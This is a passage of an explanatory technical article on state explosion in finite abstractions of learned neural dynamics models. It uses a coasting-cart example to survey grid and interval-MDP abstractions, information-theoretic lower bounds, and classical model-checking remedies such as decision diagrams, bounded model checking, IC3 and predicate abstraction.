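# State explosion and the scaling record of finite abstractions of neural dynamics models

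## What is a finite abstraction of a learned dynamics model, and what is state explosion?

A learned dynamics model is a neural network that predicts a system's next state from its current state and an action. Engineers train one when nobody has written down equations for the physics, or when the equations are too complicated to use, and then plan with it or train a controller against its predictions. Before using the result in a vehicle or a chemical plant, they will want to know whether any run of the system ends in an accident. Simulation alone cannot settle that, because a position or a temperature can take infinitely many values and a simulation tries one at a time.

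The usual way around the difficulty is to use a finite abstraction, a model with finitely many states, each representing a set of the original model's states. A program called a model checker can search the abstraction exhaustively if it is small enough. It is often too large because the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of variables, a problem called state explosion. How well this method scales matters for guaranteed-safe AI, the proposal to deploy AI only with a proof that a safety specification holds relative to a world model, which is a model of the environment's dynamics and is often learned.

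### A cart cut into cells

In a simple example, a cart moves along a straight track ten metres long. Its state consists of its position, between 0 and 10 metres, and its velocity, between −2 and 2 metres per second. Once a second, a controller pushes the cart left or right or lets it coast, and a small trained network predicts the position and velocity one second later. When the cart coasts, the network computes the new position as the old position plus the old velocity, and the new velocity as half the old one. The safety property is that the cart never leaves the track.

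The abstraction divides the position into ten cells of one metre and the velocity into four cells of one metre per second, which gives a grid of 40 cells. One extra state, which the cart can never leave, covers everything else (off the track, or too fast) and brings the total to 41 states. *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2022) uses the same kind of extra state for networks of this sort.

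The next step is to add arrows showing which states can follow which. A cart between 2 and 3 metres, moving right at between 1 and 2 metres per second, coasts for one second and ends up between 3 and 5 metres, moving at between 0.5 and 1. That range overlaps two cells, so the state gets two arrows for "coast". Repeating this for every cell and action gives a transition system, which consists of a finite set of states, the arrows between them, and labels marking the goal and unsafe states. The system is nondeterministic, meaning that one state can have several successors under the same action, because a cell doesn't specify the cart's exact position and velocity.

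Model checking automatically and exhaustively checks such a finite model against a property written in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "sometime" to ordinary logic. The cart's requirement becomes "always on the track". To check this property, the checker starts with the outside state, adds every cell that has an arrow into it, then every cell with an arrow into one of those, and stops when a round adds nothing new. No path leads off the track from the remaining cells, whatever the controller does. *Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009), the Turing Award lecture by the method's founders, describes one widely used temporal logic and gives a checking algorithm for it whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of states and arrows times the length of the formula.

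### Why the abstraction has to contain too much

An abstraction is sound when its arrows include every behaviour of the original, so that safety proved on the abstraction holds for the original too. A cart at 8.2 metres moving at 1.3 metres per second coasts to 9.5 metres and stays on the track. A cart at 8.8 metres moving at 1.9 metres per second starts in the same cell but runs off the end. If an engineer simulated only the first cart and drew only its arrow, the checker could wrongly classify the cell as safe.

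Clarke and colleagues give three conditions for a mapping from concrete states to abstract states. The mapping must send the concrete start state to the abstract start state. Wherever the concrete system can step from *s* to *t*, the abstract system must be able to step from the image of *s* to the image of *t*. A state and its image must agree on the labels that matter, such as "on the track". If all three conditions hold, any property about all possible futures that holds in the abstract system also holds in the concrete one.

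Computing exactly where a neural network sends a whole cell takes too much computation to be practical. Adams and colleagues instead find two linear functions over the cell, one that stays below the network's output and one that stays above it, and draw a box around everything in between. The box is an over-approximation, meaning that it contains every true successor as well as some points that are not successors. Suppose that for the cart in the 2-to-3-metre cell the box runs from 2.9 to 5.1 metres and from 0.4 to 1.1 metres per second. It touches four position cells and two velocity cells, which gives eight arrows where the exact calculation gave two, and the six extra arrows match nothing that the network predicts.

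Spurious behaviour arises even without this slack. In the network's own arithmetic, a cart that starts below 3 metres and slower than 2 metres per second coasts less than 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 metres further, so it stops short of 7. In the abstraction, the same cart can move to the cell from 4 to 5 metres with a speed between 0 and 1. Some carts in that cell, such as one at 4.9 metres doing 0.9, reach the next cell within a second, so there is an arrow to it. The same holds for each cell after that, so the abstract cart can move one cell a second until it drops off the end in the seventh second. Some cart can follow each arrow on this path, but no cart can follow the whole path, because a cart that did 0.9 metres per second a second ago now does 0.45, and the cell does not record that. Clarke and colleagues call such a path a spurious counterexample.

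So the check has three possible outcomes. If the abstraction contains no path off the track, the cart is safe. If it contains one and the network reproduces it from some starting point, the cart is unsafe. If it contains one that nobody can reproduce, the result is "unknown". A sound but coarse abstraction can therefore leave safety undecided, but it cannot prove something false. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with a complete abstraction, on which a controller meets a specification if and only if it does so on the original system. If an abstraction is sound but not complete, failure to find a controller does not show that none exists.

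The natural response to "unknown" is to use a finer grid, which adds states but does not always yield a proof. Halving both cell widths gives the cart's abstraction 161 states instead of 41. The spurious cart now slows to half a metre a second, and the checker can prove that the cart stays on the track for the first ten seconds. It still cannot prove that the cart stays on forever, although the sum two paragraphs earlier shows this in one line. No uniform grid of this kind can prove it, because however thin the slowest velocity cell is, it includes speeds high enough to carry the cart across the next boundary.

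### Adding chance

Real carts slip and their sensors are noisy, so Adams and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the network's prediction. From an exact starting point, the cart then lands in each cell with some probability. The states, actions and probabilities of moving between states make up a Markov decision process, or MDP.

A cell, however, contains many starting states, and the transition probabilities can differ between them. Suppose the noise in the cart's position has a standard deviation of half a metre, and ignore noise in the velocity. The chance that a coasting cart from the 2-to-3-metre cell lands between 4 and 5 metres is about 68% if the network predicts 4.5 metres, and about 2% if it predicts 3 metres. The network makes both predictions for states in the cell, so the abstraction records an interval from 0.02 to 0.68. A model whose transition probabilities are known only to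 lie within intervals is called an interval MDP. The checker computes a lower bound on the chance of staying safe from the least favourable probabilities that the intervals allow, and an upper bound from the most favourable. If the requirement is 99% and the bounds for a controller are 60% and 100%, the answer is again "unknown".

An interval MDP also requires a lower and an upper bound on the transition probability for each action and each ordered pair of cells. Even the small cart model, with 40 cells and three actions, needs 4,800 intervals.

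### State explosion in its original form

State explosion predates neural verification and comes from the study of concurrent programs and circuits, where many simple components run side by side. If each of *n* components can be in any of *k* states, the whole system can be in any of *k*ⁿ joint states, because the components' states can occur in any combination.

Two carts with 41 states each have 1,681 joint states. Three have 68,921, four have about 2.8 million, and ten have more than 10¹⁶. Clarke and colleagues estimated in 2009 that enumerating states one by one in a computer's memory could be adequate for systems of about a million states, which four carts exceed. Data has the same effect as components, since a counter with *n* bits has 2ⁿ states. Clarke and colleagues add that state explosion is unavoidable in the worst case, under the standard complexity-theory assumption that P differs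 from PSPACE, so any remedy has to exploit particular features of the system.

The joint states matter only for some properties. If the carts run on separate tracks and each must stay on its own track, a checker can handle them one at a time, and the work grows in proportion to the number of carts. If they share a track and must not collide, the checker has to account for their positions relative to one another.

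The number of states also multiplies within a single system, across variables instead of components. A grid with *k* intervals along each of *n* variables has *k*ⁿ cells, so Samari and colleagues describe the computational complexity of building a finite abstraction as exponential in the dimensions of the state and the input.

### Three kinds of system

A claim to have verified "a neural system with *n* dimensions" can mean very different things, depending on the network's place in the system and its inputs.

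In a neural network control system, the network only chooses the control input, and known equations describe the physics. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), which records a yearly friendly competition between verification tools, includes a benchmark in which a spring ties a cart to a wall and a weight on a rotating arm inside the cart damps its oscillation. Four equations describe the motion exactly, and a network with three hidden layers controls it. One task is to show that all four variables stay between −2 and 2 for 20 seconds from any starting state in a small box. The competing tools do this by computing reachable sets, which are over-approximations of all the states the system can be in at a given time, rather than by dividing the space into a grid of cells. The hard part is tracking how the network and the equations interact without the sets growing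 too large.

With learned dynamics over measured variables, the network takes the place of the physical equations. The cart on the ten-metre track belongs in this class, as do the models of Adams and colleagues. This creates a new gap, because a proof about the network is not yet a proof about the cart. Adams and colleagues define the network plus noise as the system to be controlled, so their guarantees concern that model. Samari and colleagues observe that the mismatch between a model fitted to data and the true system remains difficult to quantify. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, try to bound this mismatch for systems of up to 26 dimensions. They first compress the measurements into a latent space, a network's internal and usually lower-dimensional representation of its inputs, but they assume that the full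 state is observable, so their work still belongs in the class of measured variables.

Learned dynamics over images are far from either. If the state is a 64 by 64 greyscale picture of the cart, it has 4,096 variables with 256 possible values each. That gives about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ possible pictures, nearly all of which show no cart. Compression into a latent space reduces the number of variables, but someone must then specify which latent points mean "off the track", which is trivial on a grid of positions. Reed and colleagues make the faithful transfer of safe and unsafe regions into the latent space one of the two main requirements of their method, but they start from regions drawn in measured coordinates, which pictures don't provide.

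### Three strengths of guarantee

The strength of a verified result also depends on how the verifier obtained it. A deterministic proof covers every state in every cell and cannot be wrong by chance, as long as its assumptions hold. It can also establish a probability. For example, "The cart stays on the track with probability at least 0.9" is proved deterministically if 0.9 is a bound calculated for the whole cell. But the assumptions can be hard to confirm. The error bound of Reed and colleagues, for instance, needs a constant that limits how irregular the unknown dynamics can be. No finite set of samples can confirm that constant by itself, because the function might be more irregular between the samples.

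A proof with a stated confidence relies on random data and allows for the chance that the sample is misleading. Suppose an engineer runs 688 independent trials of the cart and sees no failure. If 1% or more of runs failed, 688 trials without a failure would occur less than once in a thousand times, so the engineer can claim with 99.9% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs fail. Samari and colleagues describe a more general version, the scenario approach, which also uses a tolerated rate of violations and a confidence. They consider it a drawback that the result is probabilistic even when the system is deterministic.

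Samples can still yield a deterministic proof if an engineer knows a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. One sample in each cell then bounds what happens throughout the cell, but the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes how to build an interval MDP with or without a Lipschitz constant. Without one, given enough sampled trajectories, each transition probability is either exactly zero or lies in an interval that excludes zero. The Lipschitz construction can enlarge the reachable sets so much that they include transitions that appeared in no sample, and some intervals then start at zero.

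Empirical agreement is the weakest of the three. The model matched reality, or the controller stayed safe, in the runs that somebody tried, but no bound covers other runs. According to Reed and colleagues, much of the work on control in latent spaces, including control from camera images, often succeeds in practice but typically lacks guarantees, so an unsafe system can pass as safe. The developers of CORA, one of the tools in the 2026 competition, use simulation only to look for violations. When a random run breaks the specification, they confirm the violation by reachability analysis because, as Sasaki and colleagues note, simulations are not sound.

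## How fast does a grid abstraction grow with the number of state variables?

The abstraction of the cart on the ten-metre track needed only 40 cells because the cart's state has two variables. The computing resources needed for each step of the same construction grow exponentially with the number of variables.

If each of *n* variables has range *L* and the cells have width *w*, there are *L*/*w* intervals along each axis, and the total number of cells is

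*N* = (*L*/*w*)ⁿ.

Halving the width therefore multiplies the number of cells by 2ⁿ, which is 4 for the cart, 64 for a system with six variables and 4,096 for one with twelve.

Bounding the network's output over each of the *N* cells takes *N* calculations per action. An output box as wide as a cell almost always overlaps two cells along each axis, so with *n* state variables each cell has 2ⁿ outgoing transitions per action. An interval MDP can need up to *N*² probability intervals per action, because Gaussian noise can move the system from any cell to any other.

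The table below shows the numbers for ten cells per axis and a single action. For the last column, we assume for illustration that bounding the network over one cell takes a millisecond.

| Variables | Cells | Ordered pairs of cells | Arrows, at two cells per axis | Time to bound the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 | 400 | 0.1 seconds |
| 4 | 10,000 | 10⁸ | 160,000 | 10 seconds |
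| 6 | 10⁶ | 10¹² | 64 million | 17 minutes |
| 12 | 10¹² | 10²⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 32 years |

Even a single drone has twelve state variables, three each for position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation. The calculations for different cells are independent, so a thousand processors would cut the 32 years to about 12 days, but a computer would still have to store and search four quadrillion arrows.

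A grid with *k* cells per axis and at most *N* states can cover log *N* / log *k* variables. Clarke and colleagues' figure of a million states is enough for six variables at ten cells per axis, or three at a hundred. Allowing a thousand times as many states adds three variables at ten cells per axis, so faster hardware and better code add only a few variables at a time.

### Latent codes that are already discrete

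Some learned world models need no grid for part of their latent state because that part is already discrete. The usual example is DreamerV3, an agent that trains its controller on imagined runs of a learned world model. In its commonly cited configuration, the discrete part has 32 variables with 32 classes each. That allows 32³² codes, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸, roughly the number of cells in a 48-dimensional grid with ten cells per axis.

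Nearly all of these codes probably never occur. A training run of 100 million steps can visit at most 10⁸ of them, fewer than one in every 10⁴⁰. But a sound abstraction has to include every code the model could reach, and we can't determine which those are from the codes seen in training alone.

DreamerV3 also carries a continuous recurrent state from one step to the next. Its predictions depend on both this state and the codes, so an abstraction would have to partition the recurrent state too. If the recurrent state had just 100 components, splitting each into two intervals would multiply the number of abstract states by another 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

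### Grids built from neural dynamics

The abstractions researchers have built from learned dynamics are tiny by comparison. In *A Transition System Abstraction Framework for Neural Network Dynamical System Models*, Yang, Mo and colleagues (2024) applied the construction to networks that predict how a person's hand moves while writing. They trained two 20-neuron networks, one on an angle shape and one on a letter P, and the resulting abstractions have 28 and 27 cells respectively. They could use these to check statements such as "every run that leaves this cell goes to that one next".

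The algorithm builds a non-uniform grid by repeatedly taking the longest remaining cell, cutting it in half, and keeping the cut only if it divides the sampled states evenly enough. It measures evenness by the increase in Shannon entropy, which is largest when half the samples fall on each side and zero when one side is empty. Cells therefore end up smaller in regions with more samples. This reduces the number of states, but if the training data contain few near-accidents, the cells will be coarsest close to the accidents, which is awkward for safety work.

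The abstraction may also be unsound. When the output box for a cell overlaps the cell itself, the abstraction gets an arrow from that cell back to itself, which means the system might stay there. Yang and colleagues delete some of these arrows, assuming that the system cannot stay in a cell forever if no sampled run stayed there for more than 100 steps. Samples can make that assumption plausible but can't prove it. If it is wrong for some cell, a checker could wrongly conclude that the system always leaves a cell in which it can remain.

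Interval MDPs have reached somewhat larger systems. *Formal Control of an Inverted Pendulum on a Cart via Stochastic Abstractions*, a master's thesis at Delft (ten Voorde, 2024), applies the method of Adams and colleagues to a cart that balances a pendulum. The four state variables are the cart's position and velocity and the pendulum's angle and angular velocity. Networks predict the motion under each of three stabilising controllers, and the interval MDP is used to compute a rule for switching between the controllers. At ten cells per axis, a four-variable system has 10,000 cells, and with three controllers it can need up to 300 million intervals.

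The guarantee again covers only the networks, so ten Voorde also ran the switching rule on the simulated physical system and compared its trajectories with the networks' predictions. The two agreed on a handful of runs, which is useful but only empirical evidence.

The amount of computation also depends on the number of actions, which a neural network can help to reduce. In *NNSynth*, Sun and Shoukry (2021) train a neural controller first and then compute transitions only for actions close to the one it recommends in each cell. (Their dynamics are a known model with a statistical correction, not a neural network.) They report speed-ups of more than 50 or even 100 times on high-dimensional systems, but the number of cells stays the same. At ten cells per axis, a hundredfold speed-up offsets the work added by two more variables if the work grows in proportion to the number of cells, but by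 only one if it grows with the number of ordered pairs of cells.

### What uneven partitions save

A uniform grid puts most of its cells where fine detail is unnecessary, so the obvious improvement is to refine only where it matters. In a grid of a million cells over six variables, halving the width of every cell along every variable gives 64 million cells. Doing this in only a tenth of the space gives 7.3 million, almost nine times fewer.

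How much adaptive refinement reduces the number of cells depends on the shape of the region that needs detail. That region is often a surface, such as the edge of an obstacle. A surface in *n*-dimensional space has *n* − 1 dimensions, so each halving of cell width along it multiplies the number of cells there by about 2ⁿ⁻¹ instead of 2ⁿ. For twelve variables, that is 2¹¹ = 2,048 instead of 2¹² = 4,096.

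A more radical approach is to learn the cells through training. *Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, 2023) starts from known equations and trains a small network to imitate them, so the network is the abstraction, not the system being abstracted. The network uses ReLU neurons, which output zero below a threshold and grow linearly above it. Each neuron divides the space in two along a flat boundary, and within any region where the on-off pattern of all neurons stays the same, the network is a linear function plus a constant. Training therefore sets the cell boundaries and fits the dynamics at the same time.

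A sound result requires a guaranteed limit on the network's error. After training, an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, looks for a state where the network and the equations differ by more than a chosen amount. If it finds one, that state is added to the training data and training continues. If it proves that none exists, the network plus a disturbance of up to that size includes every behaviour of the original system.

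The result is a hybrid automaton. It has finitely many modes (one per region), but it is not quite a finite abstraction because continuous variables keep changing inside each mode. SpaceEx, a reachability tool for such automata, then checks safety. Because the continuous motion is kept, a few dozen regions can capture a lot of the dynamics, but each region is harder to analyse than an ordinary state. Abate and colleagues note that such tools are built for models that rarely have more than a hundred modes.

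A network with 28 hidden neurons has 2²⁸, or about 268 million, on-off patterns, but most don't correspond to any point in the region of interest. A tree search that drops impossible branches early found only 12 modes for a network of that size.

Abate and colleagues compared their partitions with a mesh of equal simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. On a three-variable model of a steam governor, the mesh had an error bound of 3.58 with 24 cells and 0.89 with 192. The partitions from trained networks had an average bound of 0.27 with about 27 regions. The mesh's bound falls fourfold for each eightfold increase in cells, so at that rate it would need about 1,150 cells to reach 0.27, roughly 40 times as many as the trained networks needed.

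The networks' advantage over the mesh shrinks as the error target gets stricter. At an error of 0.18 the networks used 236 regions on average, and the same extrapolation gives the mesh about 2,100, only nine times as many. For a two-variable jet engine model the ratio falls from about eleven to three. Abate and colleagues expect the mesh to have the lower error once it has a very large number of cells, although SpaceEx could not handle an abstraction of that size. The gap may also be partly due to how the errors were calculated, because the mesh's figures are general bounds based on second derivatives, while a solver checked the networks' figures directly.

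Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate (2023) extended the method to six variables in *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction*. They also abstracted a trained neural ODE, a network that outputs the state's rate of change instead of the next state. The neural ODE is the only learned dynamics model in the table below.

| System | Source | Variables | Regions | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
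| Steam governor | Abate and colleagues | 3 | 29 | 219 seconds |
| Water tank | Edwards and colleagues | 4 | 4 to 18 | 21 seconds on average |
| Water tank | Edwards and colleagues | 6 | 11 to 25 | 426 seconds on average |
| Neural ODE | Edwards and colleagues | 2 | 4 to 7 | 18 seconds on average |

Taken alone, the neural ODE result is encouraging. Flow*, a standard reachability tool, took 205 seconds on the original network. Building and analysing the abstraction was more than ten times faster, but lost some accuracy.

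The six-variable result calls for more caution because five of the tank's six equations are linear and the only nonlinear term is a square root of a single variable. There is therefore little need to divide the state space along more than one direction, and a system with six interacting nonlinear variables would be a much harder test. The certified error is also large, at 1.3 summed over the six equations, when each rate of change varies over a range of only about 1. The error within individual regions is often smaller, but the experiment computed reachable sets for just one second and didn't test them against an unsafe region.

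Even so, the solver's average time to certify the abstraction rose from about 9 seconds with four variables to 323 seconds with six, and three six-variable runs exceeded the half-hour limit. The number of regions stayed small, but certification became harder because the solver has to reason about all the variables at once. Abate and colleagues had already attributed their method's poor scaling to SMT solving and to the limited number of modes that SpaceEx can handle.

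### A lower bound for every partition

In *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits*, Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer (2025) prove a lower bound on the number of cells that an abstraction of a given accuracy needs, whatever the shape of the cells. Even a much better way to draw the cells could not reduce their number below this bound.

They treat an abstraction as lossy compression, like storing a photograph in a smaller file that reproduces it approximately. The abstraction compresses a trajectory, the sequence of states that a system passes through in *l* steps. The encoder keeps only the name of the cell that contains the starting state. The decoder uses that name to return every path that the abstraction allows from the cell. If the abstraction is sound, the true trajectory is one of these paths.

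Information theory has a branch for such trade-offs, rate-distortion theory. The rate measures the size of the code, which in this case is the logarithm of the number of cells. The distortion measures what the code loses. To compute it, take the allowed path that lies farthest from the true trajectory, square the distance, divide by the number of steps, and average over starting states. The square root of the result is a root-mean-square error, δ. The theorem then implies that

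*N* ≥ *C* / δⁿ,

where *C* depends on the dynamics, the number of steps and the distribution of starting states, but not on δ. Replacing δ by δ/2 multiplies the right-hand side by 2ⁿ. For twelve variables, an abstraction that is twice as accurate has a minimum size 4,096 times as large.

The reason is mostly volume. A trajectory of *l* steps is a point in a space with *nl* dimensions, but the starting state determines the rest of the trajectory, so the trajectories together form a surface with only *n* dimensions. The paths that the abstraction allows from one cell form a set, and a set of radius *r* can cover at most a constant times *r*ⁿ of the surface. The *N* sets, one for each cell, must together cover the whole surface, so if *r* halves, *N* has to grow by a factor of 2ⁿ.

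The general coding theorem behind this result applies to messages on a set of any dimension *m* and gives a factor of 2ᵐ. For abstractions, *m* equals *n* because Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer assume that the possible states fill the whole *n*-dimensional space. Their theorem doesn't cover systems whose states stay on a lower-dimensional set, but the coding theorem suggests that the lower dimension would then determine the factor.

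The formula for a uniform grid has the same 2ⁿ, so better partitions can improve the constant but not the exponent. The constant can still matter a great deal. For a nonlinear system with three variables, Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer built uniform grids with 10 to 100 cells per axis and found a distortion about 100 times the theoretical minimum. Distortion is a squared error, so the error was about ten times the minimum, which in three dimensions corresponds to a factor of 10³ in cells. A grid of a million cells might in principle shrink to a thousand. The theorem rules out a smaller abstraction with the same distortion, but it doesn't guarantee that one with a thousand cells exists.

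The true optimum can be worked out in one case, the doubling map. This map takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it and drops the whole-number part, so small differences double at every step. The best possible abstraction has only twice the distortion given by the bound, which is close for such a general result. According to the formula, keeping the error at or below 0.1 takes 64 cells over five steps and about 1,500 over ten, even for a single variable. A chaotic system can therefore need many cells even when its dimension is low.

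The theorem covers only deterministic systems without inputs. It can apply to a learned model under a fixed controller, but not to a model whose controller is still to be chosen or to the noisy models that are abstracted as interval MDPs. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer leave control inputs to future work.

The theorem also averages the error over starting states, whereas safety concerns the worst case. Its minimum number of cells still applies to an abstraction with a worst-case guarantee, because if the error stays below some limit for every starting state, the average does too. Such an abstraction may need many more cells than this minimum.

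A more important limit is that the theorem is about accuracy, and a safety proof doesn't always need an accurate model. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer give an example in which every trajectory converges to a resting point. If some measure of the distance to that point at least halves at each step, 20 nested shells and a small core are enough to show that every trajectory is in the core after 20 steps, however many variables the system has. Over a long enough run, the average error becomes tiny because the system spends nearly all its time in the core.

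The coasting cart, which no uniform grid could prove safe forever, is an even simpler case. Its position plus twice its velocity never changes, because each step adds the velocity to the position and halves the velocity. The state space can therefore be split into two regions, one containing all states on the track with a non-negative velocity and a sum below 10 metres, and the other containing everything else. A cart that starts coasting in the first region never leaves it, so two abstract states are enough to prove safety. But someone has to know about the sum to choose these regions, and such quantities are not given for a trained network.

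## Which classical remedies for state explosion work on neural models?

Two abstract states were enough for the coasting cart because of one fact about its motion. Engineers who verify circuits and communication protocols have needed such reductions since the 1980s and have built tools that find many of them automatically. These tools rely on the tendency of circuits and protocols to change only a few variables in most steps, and on each variable tending to depend on only a few others. A trained network is usually fully connected, so every predicted variable depends on every input, and one evaluation changes all the predicted variables.

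Bounded model checking and predicate abstraction work on ordinary trained networks, though so far only on small ones. Decision diagrams and symmetry reduction need a network designed for the purpose. Partial-order reduction finds almost nothing to remove, and property-directed reachability has so far failed in practice. Most of the evidence comes from networks that select actions in a system with known rules, which is an easier case than learned dynamics.

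### Independent steps and interchangeable parts

Partial-order reduction suits systems whose components take turns. Suppose ten carts on separate tracks each make one move, one cart at a time. The moves can happen in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, which together pass through 1,024 joint states and all end in the same one. If the property doesn't depend on the intermediate states, the checker can follow a single order and visit only 11 states. Any two of the moves must be independent, which means that neither can enable or block the other and that both orders lead to exactly the same state.

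Partial-order reduction has no separate steps to reorder within a learned dynamics model, because each evaluation updates every variable. Two actions could still be independent if applying them in either order gave the same result. But even when the real actions have this property, the network only approximates them, and a difference in the sixth decimal place is enough to produce two distinct states. The reduction can help across networks, for instance when ten robots work in separate rooms and each has its own network, but it does not reduce the number of states within any one network.

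Symmetry reduction exploits interchangeable components. If ten identical carts share a track and must not collide, the checker can store one representative for each group of arrangements that differ only in which cart is where. With 41 states per cart, this cuts the number of joint states by a factor of 1.3 million, from 1.3 × 10¹⁶ to about 10¹⁰. That is still far too many to enumerate comfortably.

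The reduction is sound only if swapping two carts in the network's input swaps their predictions and changes nothing else. Ordinary training doesn't produce weights with exactly this property, even from symmetric data, so a designer has to build it in. A graph neural network has the property because it applies the same weights to every object. Sorting the carts by position before each evaluation and restoring their original order afterwards gives any network the same property. Neither method helps much with a single drone, because most of its twelve variables play different roles.

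### Decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram represents a set of states without listing them. It encodes each state as a string of bits and tests the bits in a fixed order, like a flow chart that ends in "in the set" or "not in the set". The diagram keeps only one copy of any identical parts and omits any test whose result makes no difference. The model checker can then run its usual search on whole sets of states by combining diagrams. Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1990) applied this to pipelined circuits in *Symbolic Model Checking: 10²⁰ States and Beyond*.

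The size of a diagram can depend heavily on the order of its tests. Suppose a diagram represents the states of ten pairs of switches in which both switches of at least one pair are on. It needs 20 nodes if it tests the switches pair by pair. If it tests the first switch of every pair before any of the second switches, it needs 2,046 nodes, because it must distinguish 1,024 cases halfway through.

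A neuron may have no variable order that keeps its decision diagram small. The neuron compares the weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold, so the diagram needs separate nodes for partial sums that could still lead to different results. With real-valued weights, each additional binary input can double the number of these sums, so there can be more than a billion after 30 inputs.

A binarized network avoids this because its weights and activations are all +1 or −1. Each neuron's output then depends only on whether at least *k* of its *n* inputs agree in sign with their weights, so the diagram only has to keep a count. In *BDD4BNN*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) prove that a diagram with on the order of *k*(*n* − *k*) nodes is enough. For a neuron with 784 inputs, one per pixel of a 28 by 28 image, and a threshold of 392, their construction uses about 154,000 nodes.

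The tool scaled to networks with 784 inputs and 200 hidden neurons, while the previous approach based on decision diagrams reached 64 inputs and 5 hidden neurons. It can count exactly how many inputs in a given region the network misclassifies, and did so 5 to 1,340 times faster than an approximate method based on a logic solver. But these analyses concern single decisions. Zhang and colleagues do not test what checking a dynamics model would require: a diagram that covers the whole state space, a checker that applies it step after step, and a network of plus and minus ones that predicts the physics well enough to be worth checking.

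A designer could also build sparse dependence into a model. *Polynomial Threshold Functions of Bounded Tree-Width* (2025) shows that diagrams of polynomial size can approximate certain probabilistic classifiers if the dependencies among the classifiers' variables form a pattern close to a tree. The dependencies in a fully connected layer are about as far from a tree as possible. Because the diagrams are approximate, a sound proof would also need a separate bound on the error.

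The largest recent application of binary decision diagrams encodes lookup tables instead of a neural network. The tables store the advice given by ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, and verification researchers often use networks trained to imitate them as a benchmark. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) encodes the advice in the original tables exactly. Each table covers nearly 90 million states. For one of them, the first diagram had 902,180 nodes, and a better order of tests reduced it to 483,638, or one node for every 186 states. The table compresses this well because neighbouring states mostly have the same advice.

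Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the imitating networks with the tables and found that they agreed in 92% to 99% of the states that require no manoeuvre, but in only 57% to 70% of those that require one. That is a strong reason to keep the table when one exists. Keeping it doesn't solve state explosion, though, because building the diagram requires reading every table entry. Engineers could tabulate a learned dynamics model on a grid and compress the result in the same way, but for the twelve-variable drone at ten cells per axis, they would have to process 10¹² table entries for each action.

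### Searching with a solver

A SAT solver works like an SMT solver but handles only formulas without arithmetic. Neither has to store the set of reached states. *FANNet* (2019), which checks how much input noise a classifier tolerates, therefore uses the solver-based model checker nuXmv, because solvers can handle more variables than checkers based on decision diagrams, which run out of memory.

Bounded model checking turns the search for an accident into one formula. The formula contains a separate copy of the state variables for each of *L* steps and requires that the first state is a start state, each state follows from the one before, and the last is unsafe. A solution is a genuine path to an accident. If there is none, the checker increases *L* and solves the new formula. The method works well when accidents happen early, but by itself it cannot rule out accidents in runs longer than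 those it has checked.

With a neural controller, the formula also contains a copy of the network for every step. Each ReLU neuron adds a choice between on and off, so a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons adds 128 choices per step and 1,280 over ten steps. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, measured the effect on networks that select actions in planning problems such as driving round a track, stacking blocks and sliding tiles. On the track, where the state space is small, their solver found a three-step crash within 37 seconds for a network with 16 neurons per layer and 317 seconds for one with 64. After 12 hours, it had checked all paths of up to 12 steps for the smaller network and 7 for the larger. It reached 4 to 6 steps with blocks, and did not finish checking the first step in the sliding-tile puzzle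 with 64 neurons per layer.

Bounded model checking remains useful for finding short paths to an accident. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) repeated the comparison with nuXmv. At least one of nuXmv's solver-based methods found an accident for each of the six networks known to be unsafe, and on three of them the fastest method was 10 to 22 times faster than the researchers' own tool. None of the accidents took more than four steps.

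Property-directed reachability, better known as IC3 after its first implementation, avoids long formulas. It keeps a series of sets, and the *i*-th set contains at least every state that the system can reach within *i* steps. When a state in one of the sets can step into an unsafe state, the solver checks whether the first state has a predecessor in the previous set. If it has none, the algorithm removes it and every similar state that the same argument rules out. Once two neighbouring sets are equal, no step leads out of them, so the system can never become unsafe. The safe region in the coasting cart's two-state abstraction is also a set that no step leaves.

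When IC3 rules out one state of a circuit, its reason often involves only a few bits, so it can rule out an enormous number of other states too. If the next state depends on every input, the reason may involve nearly all of the variables and apply to little more than the original state. Vinzent and colleagues report that nuXmv's IC3 finished none of their 27 problems within 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory, probably in part for this reason. But nuXmv has no built-in support for neural networks, while the researchers' tool calls Marabou, a solver specialised for them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that IC3 would fail with a better solver.

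FANNet had a milder form of state explosion, since the number of noise patterns grows exponentially. Naseer, Hasan and Shafique (2023), in *Scaling Model Checking for Neural Network Analysis via State-Space Reduction*, reduced the number of states and split the inputs into segments. This made the checks up to 8,000 times faster and allowed networks with about 80 times as many parameters, including the ACAS Xu networks, which have about 13,000 parameters each. These gains don't carry over directly to long sequences of steps, because FANNet analyses one decision at a time.

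### Predicate abstraction

Predicate abstraction replaces the grid with a list of yes-or-no statements about the state, and each combination of answers is one abstract state. For the coasting cart, "on the track", "velocity not negative" and "position plus twice velocity below 10" would be enough. With *p* statements there are at most 2ᵖ abstract states, however many variables the system has. The method works only if a short list of statements is enough to answer the question being checked, which can be true of a system that contains a neural network.

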